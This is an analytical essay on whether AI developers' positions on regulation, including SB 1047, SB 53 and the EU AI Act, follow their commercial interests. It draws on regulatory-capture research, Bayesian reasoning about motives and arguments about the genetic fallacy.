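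Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. Each founder gained about $1.75 billion on paper. If investors had expected the plan to damage the company, the price should have fallen. But the other developers made announcements on the same day, the shares had been moving sharply for a fortnight, and Congress may never pass anything like the plan, so one morning's price cannot show how investors thought the plan would affect the company.

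### Counting the matches

The next table compares the predictions with what the companies did. "Mixed" means that only part of a position matched the prediction.

| Rule or decision | Company | Prediction | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Mild opposition | Endorsed it | Fails |
| SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI | Mild opposition | Asked for other commitments to count instead | Fits |
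| RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic | Mild opposition | A founder criticised it; the company welcomed the final law | Mixed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI | Mild opposition | Welcomed the final law but preferred a federal one | Mixed |
| Preemption, 2025 | OpenAI | Support | Asked for relief from state laws | Fits |
| Preemption, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic | Support | Opposed it in most areas | Fails |
| Liability, 2026 | Anthropic | Opposition | Wanted existing liability kept, based on fault | Mixed |
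| Limits on open-weight models, 2026 | Anthropic | Support | Rejected a ban; wanted testing and curbs on distillation | Mixed |
| Limits on open-weight models, 2026 | OpenAI | Support | Signed the letter against them, late | Fails |
| Limits on open-weight models, 2026 | Nvidia | Opposition | Signed the letter against them | Fits |
| Chip export controls | Anthropic | Support | Supported them | Fits |
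| Chip export controls | Nvidia | Opposition | Opposed them | Fits |
| Election spending, 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | Lighter rules | Funded a campaign against state laws | Fits |
| Election spending, 2026 | Anthropic | Either | Funded a campaign for safeguards | Predicts both |
| Licensing of models, 2023 | OpenAI | Either | Advocated it | Predicts both |
| Limits on capability, 2026 | OpenAI | Either | Proposed them | Predicts both |
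| Required wait, 2026 | Anthropic | Either | Proposed it | Predicts both |
| Three federal bills, 2026 | Anthropic | Either the cheapest or the strictest on entry | Principles closest to the SAFE AI Act | Predicts both |

In five of the 18 cases, a company's interests could have explained support or opposition equally well, so these cases are not evidence. Of the other 13, six fit the prediction, four are mixed and three fail. If the mixed cases count as half right, the score is eight out of 13, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The cases are not a random sample, and several depend on one another, so the exact score matters less than the pattern.

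Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz took the positions their interests predicted in all three of their cases, OpenAI in two of its four definite cases, and Anthropic in only one of six. The rules in the Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz cases would have directly changed what Nvidia could sell or what start-ups had to spend. Similarly, the property of the delegates of 1787 explained their votes on export taxes better than their votes on the design of the Senate.

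The score also depends on what counts as an interest. If Anthropic's reputation for safety counts as a commercial asset, its support for SB 53 and its opposition to preemption both become matches, and the total rises from eight to ten. But it is then hard to imagine a pro-safety position that would not match. A study that counts reputation should first estimate its value, for instance from the prices business customers pay, and compare that with the cost of the rule.

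### The employees' letter

Employees of the same companies had called for the ability to slow down before their chief executives did. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause or any particular law. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the tools.

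A GitHub user copied the list of signers on 28 July, when *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

By 2 August Willison reported 1,324 signers. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. Ball, who had warned in 2024 about regulators of AI models, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He could have signed without changing his mind, because the signers asked for tools rather than a regulator.

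Many of these people probably own shares or options in their employers, but the list does not show who does or how much they own. Equity could have given them a reason to sign or a reason not to. Slower progress might protect their employer's lead, or it might delay the profits that would make their shares valuable. Anthropic was doing well, so the large proportion of signatures from its employees is consistent with a wish to protect its lead. One would also expect many signatures from a company that has recruited people who worry about AI. Amodei writes that many of the candidates who joined Anthropic did so because of its responsible practices.

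Comparing employers does not help much because they differ in so many ways. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, but most of them do not work on frontier models, and the value of their shares depends heavily on advertising. It is better to compare signers with non-signers at the same company, who hold the same kind of equity but in very different amounts. People who joined early usually received shares when they were cheap. A researcher could look up the job titles and starting dates of the 867 named signers on public profiles and match each with a colleague in a similar job who did not sign.

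If early employees signed less often than recent hires in the same jobs, that would suggest that large holdings discouraged signing. If they signed more often, the reason would be less clear. They would have had more to gain from protecting the company's lead, but they also joined when the company was smaller and riskier, and many of Anthropic's early employees came because they already thought AI was dangerous.

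## Do the texts of AI rules follow what industry asked for?

OpenAI and Anthropic have told legislators a great deal about what they want. To find out whether a company got what it asked for, a researcher has to compare its requests with successive drafts of the rule and see which words changed.

### Comparing requests with drafts

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Collect every draft of the rule in order, including the final text.
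2. Collect the requests that companies and everyone else made before each draft.
3. Split the drafts and the requests into single obligations, such as one deadline or one exemption.
4. Mark each company request as granted, partly granted or refused, and list the changes that nobody in industry sought.
5. For each granted request, find out who else wanted it and who opposed it.

Splitting the text into obligations is tedious but necessary. Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that scholars who compare whole documents are using the wrong unit, because a company has to obey individual commands. If two-thirds of the obligations in a typical proposal disappear or change, as Leahey finds, a company that requests many changes will probably get some of them even if nobody reads its letter.

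Requests also differ in value. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that US agencies respond readily to requests for clarification but are less likely to change the substance of a rule. If a company won nine clarifications but lost an exemption worth $50 million, counting each request equally would give it a 90 per cent success rate and overstate how much it got. Companies may also ask for more than they expect to get, which makes the number of refusals hard to interpret.

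Suppose drafters grant six of a company's ten requests. If universities and consumer groups also asked for four of those six changes, that leaves two the drafters might have made for the company alone. If the drafters also made 30 changes that no company had requested, industry was probably not their main source of ideas.

### Carpenter's standard of proof

Even a close match between industry's requests and a rule's text does not establish capture in the narrow sense. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter writes that several generations of researchers have found that official decisions correlate with the wishes of the regulated industry, but that few have shown that this amounts to capture. Officials may be representing voters, or they may have good reasons to give some companies' circumstances more weight. The industry and the public may also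 want the same thing.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Comparing texts can show that a policy changed, and a letter dated before the change can show that a company wanted it and tried to get it. Neither shows that the letter caused the change. A researcher needs the drafter's own account to show that, or wording so distinctive that it could hardly have come from anyone but the company.

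In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes passed by Congress as a benchmark for the public interest, so that an agency's rule counts as captured if special interests have pushed it away from the statute's intent. This works for a rule made under an existing law, but not for a new bill, which has no earlier statute to depart from.

The historical record contradicts a classic story of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars called this capture because fewer channels meant fewer competitors for existing stations. According to the New Rambler Review, David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that other groups had their own reasons to oppose expansion. Engineers worried about interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want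 to lose frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were split, and the strongest support for expansion came from some of them.

### Business influence on US federal rules

Most of the research comparing rules with what industry asked for concerns US federal agencies. These agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, but comments from others did not. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

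Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias. The newer result could mean that agencies favour business, or that businesses know more about their own industries and argue better. A later study by Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture from industry's sustained involvement and consistent influence, but the New Rambler Review objects that her data could not distinguish capture from "business winning arguments legitimately".

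Two recent studies suggest that comments have less influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do so because citing a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company's comment would therefore measure the agency's legal caution as much as the company's influence.

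Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied changes to individual obligations in 36 selected rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency, using a sample of 70,075 comments. Rules that attracted more comments changed more. But within a rule, neither the number of comments on an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how that obligation changed. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

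This is strong evidence against the idea that public comments drive most changes, but companies have other ways to reach an agency. A study of ninety of the same agency's rules on toxic substances found that regulated firms dominated the agency's informal meetings as well as the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. A revision that nobody requested in writing could have come from one of those meetings, or from the agency's staff correcting a mistake.

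Lobbying can also happen before there is a draft to compare. In *Ex Parte* (2014), Yackee argues that interest groups often influence what an agency proposes, or stop it from proposing anything. A company that succeeds at this stage may have nothing left to ask for in its public comment, and comparing the proposal with the final rule would not reveal its influence.

The White House budget office reviews important rules before agencies issue them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had. One would still have to read the texts to see whether the rules changed in the way the businesses wanted.

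### Three studies of influence on AI rules

No study seems to have compared industry's requests with the final texts of a large number of AI rules. Existing research describes how companies try to influence policy and what they submit.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each of the most common channels of industry influence.

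| Channel | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Controlling information, mostly by withholding it | 9 |
| The technical or social status of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Comparing drafts would not reveal most of the channels in the table. A former congressional staff member said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else in the room. A legislator who drops a clause after such a conversation may not think of it as granting a request.

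Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Companies using rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy, although many were uneasy about its influence. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, so even a small group of specialists would have struggled to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require.

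Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws. Two members of the team read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. They recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

These numbers depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. It took 25 from a collection that researchers had assembled on capture and regulation, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The numbers also depend a lot on the two readers' judgement. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. One reader took a partnership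 between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic pressure on the German government, but the other did not, and the team dropped the label.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect rules, although their title suggests they did more. By Carpenter's standard, a report that a company lobbied is evidence that it acted, but showing capture also requires evidence that the rule changed and a reason to think the change was bad for the public. Their list of mechanisms is most useful as a guide to where to look for influence.

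Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 US federal dockets related to AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals, although some scholars have warned that companies could overwhelm regulators with technical information. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

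This is good evidence against one theory of how companies influence AI rules, but citations are a poor measure of useful information. OpenAI can describe how its own models behave without citing anything, and a regulator may find that more valuable than 50 references. Some of the companies' evidence may also reach the government through their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did.

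The study did not record what each comment asked for. Many of the dockets have not led to regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcomes to test influence against. They still call companies' demands for "evidence-based policymaking" a potential delay tactic. They may be right, but a count of citations cannot support a claim about motive.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, is one of the few cases in which the drafts, a company's written requests and the drafter's response are all public. After the state senate passed the bill, Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July, offering to support it if its author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it. Wiener announced amendments on 15 August.

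| Anthropic's request | The amended bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties before a catastrophe occurs | Penalties only after harm or when a threat is imminent | Mostly granted |
| No new state agency for frontier models | Agency removed, with some of its tasks given to an existing one | Granted |
| After a catastrophe, judge a developer partly by the quality of its safety plan | A duty of "reasonable care", with the plan's quality as one factor | Granted |
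| No duty on owners of large computing clusters to check their customers | Duty kept | Refused |

Wiener also made changes that answered complaints from start-ups and investors. He replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the state with a civil one, and he exempted developers who spend less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them, so the case for the company's influence does not rest only on the match. Beard rarely had such statements from drafters. But Wiener had a reason to credit Anthropic, because a leading AI developer's approval would help him answer the charge that the bill would drive the industry out of California.

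Others besides Anthropic wanted some of the same changes. Most of the bill's opponents disliked the proposed agency, and the committee that handled the amendments is responsible for controlling state spending, so it had its own reason to avoid creating one. The use of safety plans to judge reasonable care is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. The company already had such a plan and had proposed this approach in detail, while most of the other large developers that took a position wanted to stop the bill.

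Whether the amendments were capture depends on what one compares them with. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes a rule less useful but still better than nothing. Someone who thought the original bill was right could call the amended version weakly captured, since the state lost much of its power to punish a careless developer before a disaster. Wiener could answer that a weaker bill with more support was more likely to become law.

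Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom's veto gave most of the industry what it wanted, but his stated reason, taken literally, was an argument for regulating more companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Several Democratic members of Congress and some prominent academics had also urged him to reject the bill, so even if his stated reason was a pretext, one can't assume that he was responding to the companies.

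The records that could settle this are mostly closed. California's lobbying reports, like the federal ones, do not show what companies said about the bill. State law lets the governor's office and legislators withhold their correspondence, and legislators can also withhold preliminary drafts. Anthropic's letter is available because it became public at the time. Another company could have obtained a change by telephone, and that change would have appeared in the comparison above as a response to Anthropic or to no one.

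### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and contained little about general-purpose models. In 2022, EU governments and members of the European Parliament discussed extending the high-risk duties to those models.

OpenAI sent EU officials a paper about the proposed AI Act in September 2022. The company argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. *TIME* obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023. By then the European Parliament had adopted its version of the Act, which did not treat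 general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and did not include the amendment.

Both requests therefore count as granted, and some campaigners concluded that OpenAI had got what it asked for. However, Google and Microsoft had also argued that the duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a high-risk use. The Commission's proposal, published more than a year before OpenAI's paper, followed the same logic. The Parliament may have kept to that approach without any influence from OpenAI.

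OpenAI avoided one set of obligations but later became subject to another. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Parliament added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the EU kept these in a changed form in the law it adopted in 2024. Developers must document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

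Companies had tried to limit these duties too. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the companies wanted a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing-power threshold for the strictest rules. The final Act exempts many open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not the most powerful ones. It sets the threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 US executive order. Judging whether the request for a higher threshold was granted would require knowing what figure the companies had proposed, and when.

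The code of practice explains how developers can comply with the duties for general-purpose models. The independent experts who wrote it published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, but model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained about this privileged access.

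Birhane and colleagues write in passing that the drafters "diluted" the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. They cite an article by critics including Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act for the Parliament. The March draft did make it optional for developers to consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. The final code always requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It gives them more discretion over other risks.

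Carpenter's statutory benchmark is useful here because the code exists to carry out a law. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, so a code that makes assessing that harm optional arguably falls short of the statute. That would be a shift away from the public interest as the legislators defined it, and making the assessment optional saved developers work. But the drafters may have had another reason. Discrimination depends heavily on how people use a model, and an expert could sincerely think that a company using the model to screen job applicants is better placed to test for discrimination than its developer.

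To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need every comment on each draft and the drafters' reasons for each change. The public has the drafts and general summaries of the feedback, but no complete record linking comments to changes. This matters especially for the workshops with developers, where a company could have made more detailed requests than any it published.

Companies' decisions about signing the code are further evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach.

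Meta rejected the code and Google complained about it while signing, which they would have had no reason to do if the companies had dictated it. But a signature is weak evidence that a company liked the text, since developers who don't sign must show some other way that they comply with the Act. xAI's decision is better evidence of how each chapter affected its business, because it agreed to the safety assessments but not the copyright terms. This suggests that the copyright chapter threatened its business more.

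A request can also succeed after the drafting is over. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. A researcher would therefore have recorded the request as refused in August but as partly granted in November. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to simplify the Act. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

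The EU publishes a register of senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the Commission held in 2023 were with industry. A researcher can use the register to check whether a company met an official shortly before a clause changed, but usually can't learn from it what the company asked for.

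## Why a match between interest and position may not be an explanation

A researcher may know what a drafter owned, when he bought it and what he argued for, and find that the rule he wanted would have made him richer. That does not prove he wanted the rule for the money. The legal historian G. Edward White makes this objection to Beard's argument in *The Political Economy of the Original Constitution*, writing that a framer's economic interest "hardly proves that he supported the Constitution because of that interest". The same objection applies to AI rules, and the inference can fail in several ways.

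### Beliefs that came before the stake

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, published two blog posts about AI that surpasses human intelligence. He called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and began *Machine intelligence, part 2* with a section on the need for regulation, although he generally thought that governments regulated technology too much, according to VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*.

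Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. When the company advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, critics could say that it wanted to protect its lead. But Altman had already asked for regulation before OpenAI existed. His worry about AI may have led him both to start the company and to favour the rules.

The posts do not completely rule out self-interest, because Altman already made his living from technology start-ups and by the summer of 2015 was planning a new laboratory with Elon Musk. A stake can also make someone keep a belief they already held. If Altman had stayed at Y Combinator, he might have stopped worrying about AI by now.

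Beliefs can produce a strong match between shares and positions even if the shares influence nobody. In an invented group of 1,000 AI researchers, 300 think AI is dangerous. Wherever they work, 80 per cent of the worried researchers favour strict rules, and 20 per cent of the others do. A developer with a reputation for safety hires 200 of the worried researchers and 50 of the others, and gives them all shares. Of these 250 employees, 170 (68 per cent) favour strict rules. Among the 750 people it did not hire, the figure is 28 per cent. Someone who compared shareholders with non-shareholders would find a gap of 40 percentage points, all of it due to whom the company hired.

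The same thing can happen on the other side. An investor who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated will put money into AI start-ups more readily and will also oppose rules that slow them down.

The same difficulty arises in research on lawyers. Practising lawyers tend to overestimate their own side's chances in court. Working for a client seems to distort their judgement, but lawyers also choose whom to work for, as Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. Some may have taken the case because they already thought the client was right.

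### Two explanations for one request

In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the criticism perplexing, according to The Decoder, which connected the quarrel with the company's support for SB 53, California's transparency law. Sacks thought Anthropic supported such laws because they would hurt start-ups, while Clark said the company was discussing policy on the facts. Anthropic would have supported the law if either man was right, so its support doesn't show which of them was, a problem called observational equivalence.

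The two explanations are seldom exactly equivalent, though, because one usually makes a request somewhat more likely than the other does. Bayes' rule shows how much the request should change an observer's mind:

P(S | R) = P(S) × P(R | S) / [P(S) × P(R | S) + P(C) × P(R | C)]

S is the explanation that the company acts from self-interest alone, C is the explanation that it acts from conviction alone, and R is the request. P(S) is the probability the observer gave S before the request, and P(S | R) is the probability the observer should give S after it. P(R | S) is the probability that a purely self-interested company would make the request.

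Suppose, using invented figures, that a self-interested company would make a certain request 60 per cent of the time and a company with sincere convictions would make it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees the request should put the chance of self-interest at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or 43 per cent, which is only slightly below the original 50. If the request would cost the company money, and the figures were therefore 10 per cent and 60 per cent, the chance of self-interest would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 14 per cent.

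The next table repeats the calculation for observers who start with different opinions of the company.

| Chance of self-interest at the start | After the request that suits both explanations | After the costly request |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 60% |
| 50% | 43% | 14% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |

A cynic and an admirer can both reason correctly about the first request and still disagree almost as much as before. The costly request changes the cynic's view a lot, but he still thinks self-interest is the more likely explanation.

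Much of the argument over SB 53 is therefore about which pair of figures to use. Anthropic's support looks like the costly request, but if the law costs the company little and supporting it pleases customers, the first pair could be more accurate.

A critic who wants to show that self-interest is the more likely explanation needs to find a request that a sincere company would be unlikely to make. A request for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting audits might qualify. If a self-interested company would ask for this 50 per cent of the time and a sincere one 10 per cent of the time, a critic who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would now put the probability of self-interest at 83 per cent.

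Repeating the calculation for five costly requests can show that self-interest is almost impossible only if each request is separate evidence. A company may make all five for one reason, such as a decision to build a reputation for safety.

### Interests that pull in opposite directions

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sided with Anthropic in its quarrel with Sacks (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The venture capital firm where he is a partner had invested in Anthropic. He also had an early stake in OpenAI and had been on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, since 2017 (Crypto News Navigator, *Reid Hoffman defends Anthropic amid feud with David Sacks*).

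A critic could explain Hoffman's defence of Anthropic by his firm's investment in it. If he had attacked Anthropic instead, the same critic could have pointed to his ties to OpenAI and Microsoft. To work out which position on a particular rule would serve his interests, the critic would need to know the size of each stake and how much the rule would change its value.

Disclosure forms are often too vague to show which policy would benefit someone. Imagine an official whose form lists shares in Anthropic and Nvidia, each holding worth between $1 million and $5 million. Suppose that tighter controls on chip exports would raise Anthropic's shares by 2 per cent and lower Nvidia's by 3 per cent. If she has $5 million of Anthropic and $1 million of Nvidia, she gains $70,000. If she has the reverse, she loses $130,000. A researcher could establish from the form that she has a conflict of interest,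 but could not reliably predict her position from it.

### Not knowing what a rule will do

The official's case is still fairly easy because it assumes everyone knows how the controls would affect share prices, and often nobody does. If a licensing law is as likely to raise a company's value by a fifth as to lower it by a fifth, a shareholder who cares only about money has no reason to take either side. A researcher who looks at the share price three years later may find a large gain that no drafter could have expected.

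The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that this kind of ignorance can make selfish people choose fair rules. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they considered how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If one member can act for everyone, the others will suffer from decisions they dislike. If everyone has to agree, nobody can impose anything on anyone else, but each member can hold out for better terms and bargaining may never end. A rational person prefers the number that minimizes the combined burden of unwanted decisions and bargaining.

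In Buchanan and Tullock's account, the person choosing a rule doesn't know which side he will be on in later disputes. He expects to win some votes and lose others, so he chooses the rule that would suit an average member of the group. They compare him to someone discussing the rules of a game before play starts, when no player can tell which rules will help him.

They also list what must be true for a self-interested person to want a biased rule. He must be able to predict which issues will come up and how a fair rule would decide some of them. He must dislike some of those results and know of another rule that would give him better ones. His gains under that other rule must exceed his losses under it on all the remaining issues. Finally, everyone else must agree to it.

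A developer that wants a shield against lawsuits meets all but the last of these conditions. It knows people will sue, it expects to lose some of the cases, and the shield would do it little harm in other ways. Buchanan and Tullock rule out such a provision because they assume a constitution needs unanimous consent. But Congress can pass an AI law without the consent of the people it harms.

A new regulator is different because the company cannot predict how the agency will treat it. This fits the finding that the framers' property explained their votes on specific clauses better than their votes on the general design.

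Whether uncertainty makes AI companies fair therefore depends on what they are uncertain about. OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other before, and neither can be sure of leading in two years, so each has a selfish reason to want any required wait, like the one in Dario Amodei's pacing plan, to apply equally to all frontier developers. But Anthropic can be fairly confident that it won't become a start-up with 20 employees, or a company whose main business is publishing open-weight models.

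Buchanan and Tullock warned that their argument has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition already has the advantage. The division between closed and open developers is less permanent than the racial and religious divisions they had in mind, since a company can change its business, but it may still outlast the negotiations over a bill. The argument gives us reason to expect frontier developers to be fair to one another, but less reason to expect them to be fair to everyone else.

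On this account, even a fair proposal is weak evidence of good motives, because a selfish company that could not predict its own future would ask for the same rule as an impartial company.

### Interest that works through belief

Self-interest and conviction can also explain a position together, because an interest can change what someone sincerely believes. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

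Spamann tested something close to this with 391 law students. He assigned them at random to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as the judge in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case, United States v. Newman. Afterwards they predicted anonymously how the real court would rule. More than half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had represented the defendant. The share among the judges was in between.

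Because Spamann assigned the roles at random, the students' earlier opinions cannot explain the gap. In most of the classes, the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes before. He reminded some of them that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder made no detectable difference. Giving up their roles did not make the advocates less biased, so Spamann writes of "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning".

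*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes similar results in negotiations to people weighing information selectively when it bears on their own side. One remedy that has worked in experiments is to make negotiators write down the weaknesses of their own case before they start.

A classroom exercise is very different from drafting a law, and the students had no money at stake. Still, a policy officer at an AI company spends far more than 40 minutes on her employer's side of the argument. After a year of writing letters against state AI laws, she may sincerely think them unworkable, and she might keep that opinion after leaving the company and selling her shares.

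This complicates the calculation with Bayes' rule, which compared self-interest alone with conviction alone. If the interest produced the conviction, the company will behave much as a sincere company would, and may even accept some costs. So evidence that Amodei or Altman means what he says is not evidence that his stake had no effect on him. It would be more useful to know what he would believe if he had a different stake, but we can't learn that from an interview.

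Beliefs also shape what people take their interests to be. White (2014), in *Charles Beard & Progressive Legal Historiography*, recounts Richard Hofstadter's complaint that Beard overlooked this. An Anthropic shareholder who believes uncontrolled AI might kill her children does not think the highest possible share price is good for her. A list of her property would include the shares but not the belief that determines what she wants from them.

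### Whether the rule is any good

Even if someone proved that Anthropic supported a law only for the money, the law could still be a good one. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. It would be a mistake to infer that her position is wrong. Klement adds that if the position had lost her donations, we might admire her courage, but it would be just as much a mistake to infer that she was right. People who defend AI companies sometimes overlook this second point. A company that gives up revenue for a safety rule has given good evidence that it is sincere, but the rule may still be useless.

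A selfish origin would be direct evidence against a claim only if selfish people were wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such cases are rare. Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, but a belief formed that way can easily be true.

It is better to answer an argument on its merits, even when the person making it stands to gain. Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Readers can check that reply against the history of aviation or medicine without knowing what either man owns.

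The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people are too quick to call judging a belief by its origin a fallacy. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), he recalls that the tobacco industry used to point out that Nazi Germany had banned smoking in public. That was irrelevant, because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. But he argues that when such evidence is missing, the origin of a belief is often very informative about whether to trust it.

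Much of what AI companies tell legislators is testimony, so legislators have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Hardly anyone outside a company can check its statement that an unreleased model failed to design a pathogen, or that a 30-day deadline is too short for its engineers, whereas anyone can check an argument that audits are a fixed cost.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson with no other way to choose between two experts is justified in trusting the one without a distorting interest. He cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap may be another case of reverse order, since a company might mostly commission studies of drugs it expects to do well. A reader who knows nothing about cancer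 drugs would still be wise to trust the company-funded studies less.

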